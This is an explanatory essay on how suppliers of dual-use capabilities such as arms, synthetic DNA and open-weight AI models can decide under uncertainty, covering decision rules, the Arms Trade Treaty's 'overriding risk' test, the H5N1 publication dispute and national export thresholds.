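# Decision rules for supplying dual-use capabilities when downstream use is unknowable

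## The supplier's decision and how to calculate it

A dual-use capability is a good, method, material or model that can serve both legitimate and seriously harmful ends. Export-control law often limits the term to civilian goods with military uses, but the wider sense also covers weapons, since the same rifle can be used in a lawful defence or a massacre. A supplier is anyone who sells, licenses, publishes or releases such a capability, or authorises someone else to do so, and a recipient is anyone who ends up able to use it. Governments that license arms exports, companies that make DNA to order and laboratories that publish AI models are all suppliers in this sense. They work under very different laws, but they all must decide before the recipient acts, and often before anyone could know what the recipient will do.

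### Three suppliers

To export military goods, a company usually needs a licence, which is a government's permission to send particular items to a particular destination. The application names an end user, the person or body supposed to hold and use the items there, but goods do not always stay with that end user. A British subsidiary of the engine maker Cummins built an engine for a Nimr, an Emirati armoured personnel carrier, with a data plate dated June 2016. According to Middle East Eye's *Sudan militia implicated in war crimes used UK military equipment, UN told*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, a photograph of that plate later formed part of the evidence that British equipment had reached the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. Cummins replied that it had reviewed its past transactions and found no military sale destined for Sudan. The photograph and the reply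 can both be accurate if the engine went to one country and the vehicle was then sent on to another, which export officials call diversion.

The evidence is open to dispute. The Sudanese army, which is at war with the Rapid Support Forces, compiled the dossiers that went to the UN. UK Parliament's *United Arab Emirates* (2026), a written answer to an MP, says the British government reviewed over 3,000 licences and found no evidence of British weapons or ammunition in use in Sudan, though an engine is neither a weapon nor ammunition. The delay can also be shorter. The German broadcaster DW reported that researchers had traced an anti-tank weapon that went from a factory in the EU to the United States, then to a party in the Syrian war, and then to Islamic State in Iraq within two months.

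A company that sells synthetic DNA sees a customer's name and a sequence, but not what happens in the customer's laboratory. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* acknowledges that the technology is fundamental to American biotechnology and open to deliberate misuse. Suppliers began screening orders voluntarily, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how the practice gradually moved into government policy. On 5 November 2026, the US government went further by requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify each customer's identity and screen orders for dangerous sequences (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy does not cover other buyers, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*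 urges Congress to close this gap. Benchtop machines make the supplier's position even harder, because the buyer may not have chosen yet which sequences to produce.

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an AI model for software engineering and other professional work, with open weights (Amazon, 2026). Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training that determine a model's output, and open weights are ones that anyone may download. Users can download Ergo's weights from the public repository Hugging Face, run the model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon cannot know who will eventually have a copy, because every copy can be copied again.

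In all three cases, the supplier commits first, the capability spreads, and only then do people use it well or badly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a formal model of AI release with the same sequence, in which a laboratory commits to a release policy, capabilities diffuse among attackers and defenders, and the harms and benefits follow. The cases differ in how much the supplier can take back. A government can revoke a licence, which stops future shipments but does not recover goods already delivered. A DNA company can decline the next order. A laboratory can cut off a user if it runs the model on its own servers, but not after it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible and stresses what developers do beforehand.

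Besides supplying or refusing, a supplier can usually mitigate, which means taking any step that lowers the risk of misuse while letting supply go ahead. For arms, the treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015) mentions extra documents, certificates, assurances and programmes that the exporting and importing states run together. According to SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, the treaty's procedure is that the exporting state assesses the risk, considers whether it can mitigate it, and only then decides on refusal. For AI models, Commey compares hosted access, early access for selected defenders, open weights with built-in safeguards, and open weights with hardly any. Each mitigation is a further option with its own drawbacks and its own chance of failing. These extra options do not change the form of the calculation, which is easiest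 to follow with two.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How far a supplier can calculate depends on what it knows about the probability of each outcome. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished chances that can be measured from chances that cannot. *Decision Theory*, a textbook by the philosopher Hansson (1994), turns this distinction into a scale. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probability of every outcome, as a casino does. Under uncertainty, it knows the probabilities only in part. Hansson's example is a morning when the chance of rain is certainly between 5 and 99 per cent. Under ignorance, it knows no probabilities, and in the worst case it does not even know all the possible outcomes.

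Suppliers hardly ever face risk in this strict sense. (Legal phrases such as "overriding risk" use the word in its looser, everyday sense, which covers the whole scale.) The 2016 engine case involved uncertainty. According to Middle East Eye, the British government already knew by then that the Emirates had sent Nimr vehicles to militias in Libya and Somalia in breach of a UN embargo. From this it could infer that the chance of another diversion was well above zero, but it could not calculate the probability.

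A laboratory that publishes model weights also doesn't know who the recipients will be. It therefore can't ask for papers or check a record, as a licensing officer can when in doubt about a named end user. Some future recipients have not yet heard of the model, and some who will misuse it have not yet formed the intention.

Not knowing how a capability will be used is not enough, by itself, to decide whether to release it. Hansson points out that raising pensions might lead to nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events, but so might leaving them alone. Unknown possibilities count against an option only where the alternative carries fewer of them. A supplier who cites the unforeseeable effects of a release therefore has to consider the unforeseeable effects of withholding it too. Release may plainly carry more unknowns when the capability is a new kind of organism, but this is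 much less clear for one more model among several similar ones.

### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

Suppose that supplying a capability to an applicant who uses it legitimately does 1 unit of good, and that supplying it to one who misuses it does 400 units of harm. Refusing has a value of zero in both cases. Suppose also that one applicant in 1,000 would misuse it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real capability. The unit could be money, lives or anything else that measures good and harm on the same scale.

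| Option | Legitimate use | Misuse | Worst outcome | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | +1 | −400 | −400 | 400 | +0.599 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Supplying has an expected value of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 400, or 0.599 units per applicant, and refusing has an expected value of zero, so a supplier who maximises expected value supplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2020) describes maximising expected value as the orthodox rule for choice when outcomes are uncertain.

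Maximin needs no probabilities. The supplier looks only at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means refusal. John von Neumann proposed the rule for play against an intelligent opponent, and Abraham Wald extended it to choices whose outcomes depend on nature rather than an opponent. Recipients fall somewhere between the two, since most do not want to defeat the supplier's purposes, but the few who do will hide it.

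Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced, also uses no probabilities. Regret is how much better the supplier would have done with hindsight: 1 unit for refusing a legitimate applicant and 400 for serving a misuser. The supplier chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to refuse.

The two cautious rules, maximin and minimax regret, agree here, but they can disagree. Hansson compares three ways to store nuclear waste, each with one payoff if the rock stays stable, one if there is a geological catastrophe and one if humans intrude. One method has payoffs of −1, −100 and −100, and another has −20, −50 and −110. Maximin selects the first because its worst payoff is −100 rather than −110. Minimax regret selects the second because its payoff is never more than 20 units below the best available in the same circumstances, while the first method's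 can be 50 below. In the supplier's table, the supplier refuses under maximin if misuse does any harm at all, but under minimax regret only if the harm from misuse exceeds the benefit of legitimate use.

Taken literally, then, maximin would end the supply of nearly everything, including kitchen knives. Its recommendation to refuse also depends on the zero in the bottom row, which assumes that refusal does no harm. The preamble to the Arms Trade Treaty recognises the interest of states in acquiring arms for self-defence, and a state that cannot get them may be overrun. In Commey's model, a restriction can delay the defenders of computer systems more than their attackers. If refusal could leave a recipient defenceless, with a loss of 500 units, refusing would have the worst possible outcome, and a supplier following maximin would have to supply.

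### The break-even probability

Suppose 1,000 people apply and exactly one would misuse the capability, but the supplier cannot tell which. Supplying everyone produces 999 units of benefit from the legitimate users and 400 units of harm from the misuser. The expected net value is 999 − 400 = 599 units, compared with zero for refusing everyone.

How common would misuse have to be before supply stopped being worthwhile? Write *B* for the benefit of one legitimate use, *H* for the harm of one misuse, and *p* for the probability that a given applicant is a misuser. The expected value of supplying that applicant is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives

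*p* = *B* / (*B* + *H*) = 1 / (1 + 400) = 1/401, or about 0.25 per cent.

This is the break-even probability, below which supply has positive expected value and above which refusal is better. The assumed rate of 0.1 per cent is below it and gives a surplus of 599 units, but two misusers among the 1,000 would reduce the surplus to 198 units, and three would turn it into a loss of 203.

Medicine uses the same calculation. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the gain from treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm from treating a healthy one. If supply replaces treatment and a legitimate applicant replaces a sick patient, the formula gives 400/401, or 99.75 per cent,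 as the lowest probability of legitimate use at which to supply. This is one minus the break-even probability of misuse. Under this rule, a supplier who is 99 per cent certain that an applicant is honest should still refuse.

Djulbegovic and colleagues add two cautions that apply here. First, the probability and the value of an outcome must be independent. An official who scores a misuse at only 400 because it is unlikely, and then multiplies that score by a small probability, counts the low probability twice. Second, the decision-maker's own values move the threshold. A supplier who gives harm to outsiders double weight has a break-even probability of 1/801, about 0.12 per cent, which is still just above the assumed rate. The decision in the example changes only when the harm from one misuse is scored above 999 units. Djulbegovic and colleagues also report that clinicians have made little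 use of the original model because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Export officials and AI laboratories may well react similarly.

The formula gives an exact threshold, but the supplier usually has only a rough estimate of the chance of misuse to compare with it. If the supplier can say only that between one applicant in 2,000 and one in 100 is a misuser, the expected value of supply ranges from about 0.8 units per applicant to minus 3, which doesn't settle the decision. One old remedy is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there are no grounds for thinking one likelier than another. With two possibilities, legitimate use and misuse, this makes the chance of misuse one half and rules out supply. But, as Hansson objects, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A supplier who wanted a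 more favorable answer could list 400 kinds of legitimate use beside one kind of misuse and get a chance of misuse of exactly 1/401, the break-even point.

Expected value itself is also open to doubt. The best argument for using it is that gains and losses average out over many cases. In Hansson's road safety example, if seat belts cut the expected number of deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people really will survive each year. The argument fails for a single rare event, and it fails altogether for a catastrophe too large for any number of good outcomes to offset. A supplier with one applicant will either gain 1 unit or lose 400, so it never receives the expected value of 0.599 units.

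The sum also leaves out who bears the loss. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory with a gas leak can either send in a repairman who will very probably die or vent the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a small risk each. Venting would kill more people on average, but Hansson holds that a rational person may choose it to avoid sacrificing one individual. In the supplier's example, the 999 legitimate users get the benefits and the 400 units of harm fall on people who were not applicants, so adding the two together is a moral choice as well as a calculation.

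### Four rules and four questions

Laws, treaties and company policies have mostly not adopted the formula as it stands. Four rules are in use or on offer:

1. Weigh the risk of harm against the benefit and refuse if the risk is greater, which is how the commentary *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* reads part of the Arms Trade Treaty's test of "overriding risk".
2. Refuse once misuse reaches a set likelihood, such as a "substantial" risk in Canadian law or a "clear" risk in British and EU export criteria.
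3. Restrict supply on a credible possibility of grave harm, before anyone has shown that harm to be likely, as precautionary principles advise.
4. Count only the harm that supply adds to what recipients could do with the means they already have, known in debates about AI as marginal risk.

The rules differ on four questions, which the example illustrates. The first is whether the benefits of supplying a particular applicant may still outweigh a clear risk that this applicant is the misuser. The second is where a figure like one in 1,000 comes from, given that applicants with bad intentions hide them and those with good intentions may change their minds. The third is how the 599 units change when the supplier makes the same decision repeatedly, or when many suppliers each make a small part of it. The fourth is whether a misuse still counts as a loss of 400 units if the misuser, once refused,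 could have bought the same thing from someone else.

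## Weighing risk against benefit: the "overriding risk" test

The Arms Trade Treaty is the best-known example of a rule that a supplier should weigh harm against benefit, although its states parties disagree about whether it contains such a rule. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2013, and it came into force in December 2014. It covers conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms, and their ammunition and parts. The test governs a smaller part of the trade than the treaty's membership suggests. *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Beijer, 2021) reports 110 states parties by mid-2021. Eight of the 25 largest exporters of major arms, including the United States and Russia, were still outside the treaty, and those eight accounted for 62 per cent of recorded exports between 2016 and 2020.

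### Articles 6 and 7 in order

Before a state weighs risk against benefit, it must apply Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty, which prohibits some transfers whatever their benefits. A state may not authorise a transfer that would breach a UN Security Council measure, such as an arms embargo, or another agreement it has joined, such as the convention against anti-personnel mines. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. Each state judges for itself how much awareness amounts to knowledge.

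If Article 6 does not forbid an export, the exporting state assesses under Article 7 the potential that the arms would contribute to or undermine peace and security. It also assesses the potential that they could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the laws of war or human rights law, or an offence under treaties on terrorism or organised crime that the state has joined. "Would" sets a higher standard than "could". *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* reads "would" as requiring a high probability, which suspicion or even firm conviction cannot establish without evidence. For violations, it is enough that the arms could be used in this way. Including facilitation widens the test further, to cover rifles that soldiers use to round up people whom others later execute with different weapons.

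Next, the state considers whether any measures could reduce the risks it has found. It might ask the recipient for a certificate promising not to re-export the arms, inspect the arms after delivery, help secure the stores that will hold them, or train the troops who will carry them. But many of these measures take effect long after officials decide on the licence. Beijer adds that some also become less effective over time. For example, a delivery certificate shows that the arms reached the right user but gives no lasting assurance that they will stay there.

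Finally, under paragraph 3, the state must refuse the export if it determines that an "overriding risk" of any of the negative consequences remains. A later paragraph encourages but does not require the state to reassess a licence when new information arrives.

Paragraph 3 does not specify what the risk must override, and most of the dispute comes from that gap. Under what *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* (Vestner, 2019) calls the literal interpretation, a state must refuse an export if its negative consequences outweigh its contribution to peace and security, and may approve it if the contribution outweighs them. Several governments have declared that they instead read "overriding" as a set likelihood of harm. *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty*, by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, interprets an overriding risk as one that mitigating measures cannot substantially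 reduce or eliminate. Taken alone, this reading would block an export over a tiny risk that no measure could reduce. The clinic is mainly concerned with larger risks, and doubts that any measure could effectively mitigate a clear or substantial risk of a serious human rights violation.

### How "overriding" entered the text

In July 2011 the chair of the preparatory talks circulated a draft that forbade a transfer where there was a "substantial risk" of serious violations. A draft of 3 July 2012 kept that threshold but replaced the ban with an "overriding presumption against authorization", which a state could presumably rebut. By 26 July the draft applied "overriding" to the risk instead, and required refusal where there was an "overriding risk". Several states tried to restore "substantial" or a similar word, and were still trying at the final conference in 2013. According to *Art.7 Export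 and Export Assessment*, at least one influential state wanted to remain able to arm regimes under pressure, and in certain cases armed groups, despite a risk of misuse.

Beijer explains why so many governments wanted discretion. Some importing states disliked the idea that a strong treaty might let outsiders question their choice of weapons. Others hoped it would give importers a right to buy, which alarmed restrictive exporters because they might have had to reverse a refusal. Exporters that treat arms sales as part of foreign policy wanted to be free to give an alliance more weight than other considerations. Hardly anyone wanted an international body to decide individual cases. The negotiations also required consensus, which gave cautious governments extra leverage.

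Beijer thinks the structure of Article 7 also points towards balancing. Earlier export criteria mostly listed reasons to refuse, though governments also considered reasons to approve. Article 7 makes one of those reasons explicit by requiring the state to consider whether the export would contribute to peace and security. It would be hard to see why the state must consider this if the answer could never affect the decision. On this reading, "overriding" means that the risk is weighed against that contribution.

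This is good evidence that the text permits balancing, but weaker evidence that the parties agreed on it, since a vague word can win consensus because each government expects to read it in its own way. The April draft of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7* (2024) lists how responding governments interpret "overriding risk". They gave "substantial risk", "clear risk", "high" potential, variants of "more likely than not" and a risk that they cannot mitigate sufficiently, but the draft records no government describing an open comparison with benefits. *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment* accepts that a threshold might in time become the authoritative interpretation if enough states keep to such readings.

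### The French and Spanish texts

The treaty is equally authentic in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, so the English word "overriding" has no priority. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter presumes that a term means the same in every authentic text. If a difference remains after the usual methods of interpretation, the interpreter looks for the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

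The French text has *risque prépondérant*, which can mean either a risk that outweighs the benefits or one that will probably come about. The adjective comes from a Latin verb for weighing more, which suits the first reading. But lawyers also use the metaphor of weight for probability. In an American civil court, a party proves a fact by a "preponderance of the evidence" when the fact is more likely than not.

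The treaty's Spanish text originally required refusal where there was a *riesgo manifiesto*, a manifest or obvious risk, which is much closer to the "clear risk" of European export criteria than to a weighing of risk against benefit. The UN proposed corrections to the French and Spanish texts in May 2013, no state objected by the August deadline, and the phrase became *riesgo preponderante*. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Corrección de errores de la aplicación provisional del Tratado sobre el Comercio* (2013), a notice in Spain's official gazette, prints the old and new wording side by side. The correction removed the best linguistic argument for reading the test as a pure threshold, and it brought the Spanish into line with the French, which is itself ambiguous.

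The English and Spanish texts of Article 6 still differ. The English forbids a transfer when the state knows that the arms "would" be used to commit the listed crimes, while the corrected Spanish version, the United Nations' *Tratado sobre el Comercio de Armas*, says *podrían utilizarse* ("could be used"). The 2013 notice lists a change to another phrase in the same paragraph but not to this one. Read literally, the Spanish would extend the absolute ban from known atrocities to possible ones. Almost any weapon could be used for a war crime, so very little would be left to weigh under Article 7. The English is probably the better guide here, because only that reading gives both articles a practical role.

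### The case for balancing

Under a likelihood rule, the decision depends only on the probability of misuse, while under balancing it also depends on how much harm the misuse would do and how much benefit refusal would forgo. In the earlier example, where one of 1,000 applicants is a misuser who would do 400 units of harm, a supplier who balances will supply. If the harm were 5,000 units, the net benefit of supplying would be 999 − 5,000 = −4,001, and the supplier would refuse.

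The probability of misuse is the same in both cases. A supplier who refuses only when misuse is more likely than not would supply both times, and one who refuses at a probability of one in 2,000 would refuse both times, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Neither rule treats a rifle differently from a pathogen unless somebody sets a separate threshold for each, which requires weighing severity.

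Refusal may have costs too. Suppose that it leaves each legitimate applicant 10 units worse off, perhaps because the applicant then cannot defend itself.

| Cost of the misuse | Cost of refusal to each legitimate applicant | Supply all 1,000 | Refuse all 1,000 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | +599 | 0 | Supply |
| 5,000 | 0 | −4,001 | 0 | Refuse |
| 5,000 | 10 | −4,001 | −9,990 | Supply |

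In the last row, both options are bad, but supplying is less bad. Defenders of the balancing reading have such cases in mind when they mention a state facing invasion or people who need weapons to resist genocide. The British government reasoned in a similar way when it kept supplying parts for the F-35 fighter jet despite a clear risk of misuse.

The same calculation can include mitigation. In the second row, where the misuse does 5,000 units of harm and refusal does none, suppose the supplier can run a check that reduces each legitimate applicant's benefit by 0.1 units and has a nine in ten chance of exposing the misuser. The benefits fall to 899.1 units, but the expected harm falls to 500, so supplying with the check is worth about 399 units. If the chance of exposing the misuser is only four in five, the expected harm is 1,000 and supplying still produces a net loss of about 101 units.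 An official who is too hopeful about a certificate or a training course can therefore turn a refusal into an approval without seeing any change in the recipient. This is a good reason for the caution about slow or temporary measures.

### No common scale, and an interested judge

The example works because somebody has already expressed every good and harm in the same unit. Article 7 provides no such unit. A government might have to weigh a steadier border or a stronger ally against the torture of prisoners. Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, objects that balancing comes very close to saying that the end justifies the means, which he regards as contrary to the theory and practice of human rights. A prisoner's right not to be tortured is supposed to hold even when torture would be useful to others. It would be odd if a distant government could discount that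 right because the shipment that contributed to the torture also helped to stabilise a region.

One reply to this is that a supplier can often compare harms and benefits without measuring them exactly. In the original example, the supplier only needs to know whether the misuse would do more or less than 999 units of harm. Another is that people whom a refused shipment would have protected also have rights, and a fixed threshold sets in advance how much their protection counts. These replies answer the complaint about measurement fairly well, but they don't answer all of Clapham's objection. A state that sends a weapon into an abuser's hands contributes to the abuse, whereas a state that refuses usually only fails to prevent a harm. Anyone who thinks this difference matters morally will want harms to weigh more than equal benefits, or will want some harms to rule out a transfer whatever its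 benefits. Article 6 does treat some harms this way, but only where the state already knows what the arms would do.

The more practical problem is that the exporting state does the weighing and also gains from the sale. Paragraph 1 mentions peace and security, not profit, but no treaty defines "peace and security", and a government can count its own national security within it. Vestner studied 58 governments' public reports on how they carry out the treaty, as well as the laws and policies of 20 states, and found that the main peace and security argument for exports was their effect on the exporter's own defence industry. At least two states ban arms exports unless a special foreign or security policy interest justifies them, and count maintaining the national arms industry as such an interest. Vestner thinks all exporting states arguably consider economic and commercial interests to some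 extent, though few write this into their criteria.

Outsiders can't easily check the result of this weighing. The national rules don't specify how much weight each factor receives, and Vestner's interviews and questionnaires with officials didn't show it either. Beijer would reply that governments weighed such things long before the treaty, and that it is better for the treaty to state the comparison openly. The treaty does make public the question that officials must now ask, but that doesn't help much if they keep the answer secret.

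The treaty puts some limits on a state that has an interest in the sale it is assessing. The assessment must be objective and non-discriminatory, and a state that performs its obligations in good faith cannot reach a manifestly unfounded conclusion. Amnesty International has described a stricter form of balancing, in which the exporter must first demonstrate, in a clear and identifiable way, that the shipment would make a lawful contribution to peace and security, and then show that the possible harms are not grave and likely enough to override that contribution. This puts the burden of proof on the exporter and would exclude a benefit that consists only of keeping a factory open, but someone other than the exporter would still need to examine the proof.

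### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, biosecurity advisers had to weigh risk against benefit in public for a capability that consisted of information. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 seldom infects humans, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

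A list of the mutations that let the virus spread through the air might help a public health laboratory recognise a dangerous strain in poultry, but it might also help someone make one. Neither journal could choose its readers, and a published method is as hard to recall as published model weights.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research open to misuse, reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. The board's members explained in January 2012 that they saw real value in the work for public health, but that the potential harm was unusually large. They did not claim that misuse was likely, so their first recommendation depended on the severity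 of the harm, much as in the 5,000-unit case above.

The US government meanwhile looked for a way to give the missing details to scientists with a legitimate need for them. This would have kept most of the benefit and removed most of the risk, but it failed on practical grounds. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, flu researchers and health officials could not quickly settle who would hold the details, who would qualify to see them or how recipients would keep them secret. Many people had a good reason to see them, because surveillance depended on laboratories in many countries. American export controls exempt openly published research, but details under restricted circulation might lose that exemption, and sharing them abroad could then require licences. The participants concluded that publishing both papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing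 partial versions at once.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 for publication of Fouchier's after some further clarification. The majority gave several reasons:

- The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to endanger public health or national security.
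- New evidence suggested that knowledge of particular mutations could improve international surveillance.
- Preparation for a pandemic depended on countries sharing information freely, and restrictions could damage that cooperation.

The board had also learned more about how dangerous the viruses were. Fouchier made clear that ferrets which caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what early accounts had suggested. In the formula, the estimated probability and severity of misuse had fallen, the estimated benefit had risen, and the attractive middle option was no longer available. A board that weighs risk against benefit should be willing to change its recommendation when so many of its inputs change. Under a fixed rule against publishing recipes for dangerous viruses, none of these changes would have affected the decision.

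But six members reviewed the same revised paper by Fouchier and came to the opposite view, which shows how much the result depends on individual judgement when there is no agreed way to measure risk against benefit. The episode also raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed publication of Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to NIH officials that the agenda and choice of speakers in March had been designed to produce the result that followed. NIH had paid for the research and also ran the board's secretariat. Osterholm was on the losing side, and his letter doesn't prove that the majority was wrong, but it does suggest that a body weighing a funder's projects shouldn't rely on that funder to organise its evidence.

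The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of controlled technology, so he also had to wait for its approval. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The 2017 criteria for funding

By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the experiment is over and several people know how to do it. American policy accordingly moved the weighing to an earlier point, the decision to fund. In December 2017, as it ended a funding pause that had begun in 2014, the US government adopted the P3CO framework, named after "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It applied to proposals for funding from the US health department that officials reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind. To be eligible, a proposal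 had to meet eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential risks are justified when compared with the potential benefits to society.
4. No feasible and equally effective method could answer the same question at less risk.
5. The investigator and institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond rapidly to accidents and security breaches.
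6. The researchers can be expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government and the institution to oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

Only the third criterion compares risk with benefit. The others limit what can enter that comparison or what can follow from it. Under the fourth, for example, a benefit cannot justify a dangerous experiment if a safer one would produce the same knowledge. The second requires the pathogen to be dangerous, which stops researchers from claiming that they are preparing the world for a virus that nature would never produce. Article 7 has no equivalent of either of these criteria, so an exporting state need not ask whether the recipient could achieve the same security with a less dangerous weapon.

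The framework did less to solve the problem of judges having a stake in the outcome. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer to the wider health department for review, so the department applied the eight criteria only to projects that their prospective funder thought might qualify. In January 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant and recommended that it set a standard.

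A broader federal policy, issued in May 2024, replaced the P3CO framework on 6 May 2025 and kept the comparison of risks with benefits. The day before it took effect, a presidential order on gain-of-function research instructed officials to revise or replace the new policy.

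## Refusing above a set likelihood of misuse: "substantial", "clear" and "known" risk

A supplier can set in advance how likely misuse must be before it has to refuse. It still has to estimate the probability of misuse, but it doesn't weigh that against the benefits. Governments that license arms exports have set very different thresholds, and much of the difference comes from words such as "might", "could" and "would". The table starts with the rule that requires the least proof that misuse will happen.

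| Standard | Who has adopted it | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Clear risk | UK and EU export criteria | A "clear risk" that the items "might be used" for repression or serious violations |
| Substantial risk | Canadian statute; New Zealand's treaty declaration | Canada: a "substantial risk" that the export "would result in" a listed harm. New Zealand: a "substantial risk" of such a harm |
| More likely than not | Liechtenstein's and Switzerland's treaty declarations; US policy from February 2023 to March 2025 | Liechtenstein: harms "more likely to materialise than not". US: "more likely than not" |
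| Actual knowledge | US policy of 2018, reinstated in April 2025 | "Actual knowledge" that the arms will be used for listed crimes |

The order is approximate, since none of these governments has attached a number to "clear" or "substantial".

### How "clear" and "might" combine

The British criteria, published on UK Parliament's website, require the government to refuse a licence when it finds a "clear risk that the items might be used" to carry out or help with internal repression. Repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. A parallel paragraph applies the same test to serious violations of the laws of war, and the EU's 2008 common position also pairs "clear risk" with "might". Officials apply the criteria case by case, according to HM Government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*.

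Under a rule that refuses exports when there is a "clear" risk that they "might" be misused, the misuse only has to be possible, but the risk of it has to be evident from the facts. Suppose a foreign army orders mortars for one of its ten brigades and will not tell the exporter which one. Three of the brigades have a documented record of shelling villages. If each brigade is equally likely to receive the mortars, the chance that they will go to one of those three is 30 per cent. An official could reasonably call this a clear risk that the mortars might be used against civilians, because the evidence for it is solid, even though they will probably go to a brigade with a clean record. An unsigned letter accusing all ten brigades would be more alarming, but it would not make the risk clear.

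The EU's guide for licensing officials explains that "clear risk" requires less evidence than certainty of misuse would, but neither the guide nor the criteria set a minimum probability. If "clear" referred only to the quality of the evidence, officials would have to refuse almost every sale to an army, because even a well-measured risk of one in 1,000 would be enough for refusal. Officials must therefore also decide how large the risk has to be, which the criteria leave to their judgement.

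### The national declarations and American policy

When they joined the Arms Trade Treaty, three governments made declarations, published in the UN's treaty record, on how they read "overriding risk". New Zealand considers that it must decline an export if it finds a substantial risk of any of the treaty's listed consequences, but it doesn't define "substantial". Liechtenstein and Switzerland consider that they must refuse whenever one of those consequences is more likely than not, even after allowing for mitigation. Both say the term "encompasses" this duty, so they may also refuse when the likelihood is lower. The treaty has 118 parties, and one government's declaration doesn't bind the others.

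The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and the US standard depends on presidential policy. In February 2023 the Biden administration adopted a policy of refusing a transfer if it assessed that the recipient would more likely than not use the arms to commit or facilitate genocide, crimes against humanity or other serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. President Trump rescinded that policy in March 2025, and in April ordered officials to return to his own policy of 2018. The 2018 policy forbids a transfer only when the government has actual knowledge, at the time of authorisation, that the arms will be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Officials may still weigh human rights among many other considerations, and separate statutes restrict assistance to abusive units. An executive order of February 2026 added an "America First"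 arms transfer strategy, which mainly concerns the buyers and production lines to favour.

If officials put the chance of atrocities at 60 per cent, the 2023 policy required them to refuse, but the 2018 policy doesn't, because it requires actual knowledge. A government seldom has actual knowledge of a future crime unless the recipient has announced it or is already committing it with the same weapons. Article 6 of the treaty, which bans arming known atrocities, uses a similar word, but Liechtenstein and Switzerland interpret knowledge less strictly, as having "reliable information providing substantial grounds to believe" that the weapons would be used for atrocities. A government that reads "actual knowledge" more strictly can avoid the duty to refuse by not investigating.

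### Canada's duty to refuse

Canada shows most clearly how a likelihood test works in practice, because its law makes refusal compulsory when the test is met and its foreign ministry has published a definition of the test and a long application of it. The Government of Canada's *Export and Import Permits Act* (1985), as amended so that Canada could join the Arms Trade Treaty, requires the foreign minister to first consider the consequences listed in Article 7 of the treaty, which range from undermining peace and security to serious violations of humanitarian law. The Canadian list also includes serious gender-based violence and serious violence against women and children.

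The minister then considers what mitigation is available. If there is still a substantial risk that the export "would result in" any of these negative consequences, the minister "shall not issue a permit". Since September 2019, when these provisions took effect, the minister has had no discretion to approve such an export. When the risk is less than substantial, the minister has no duty to approve the export and may refuse a permit on wider policy grounds.

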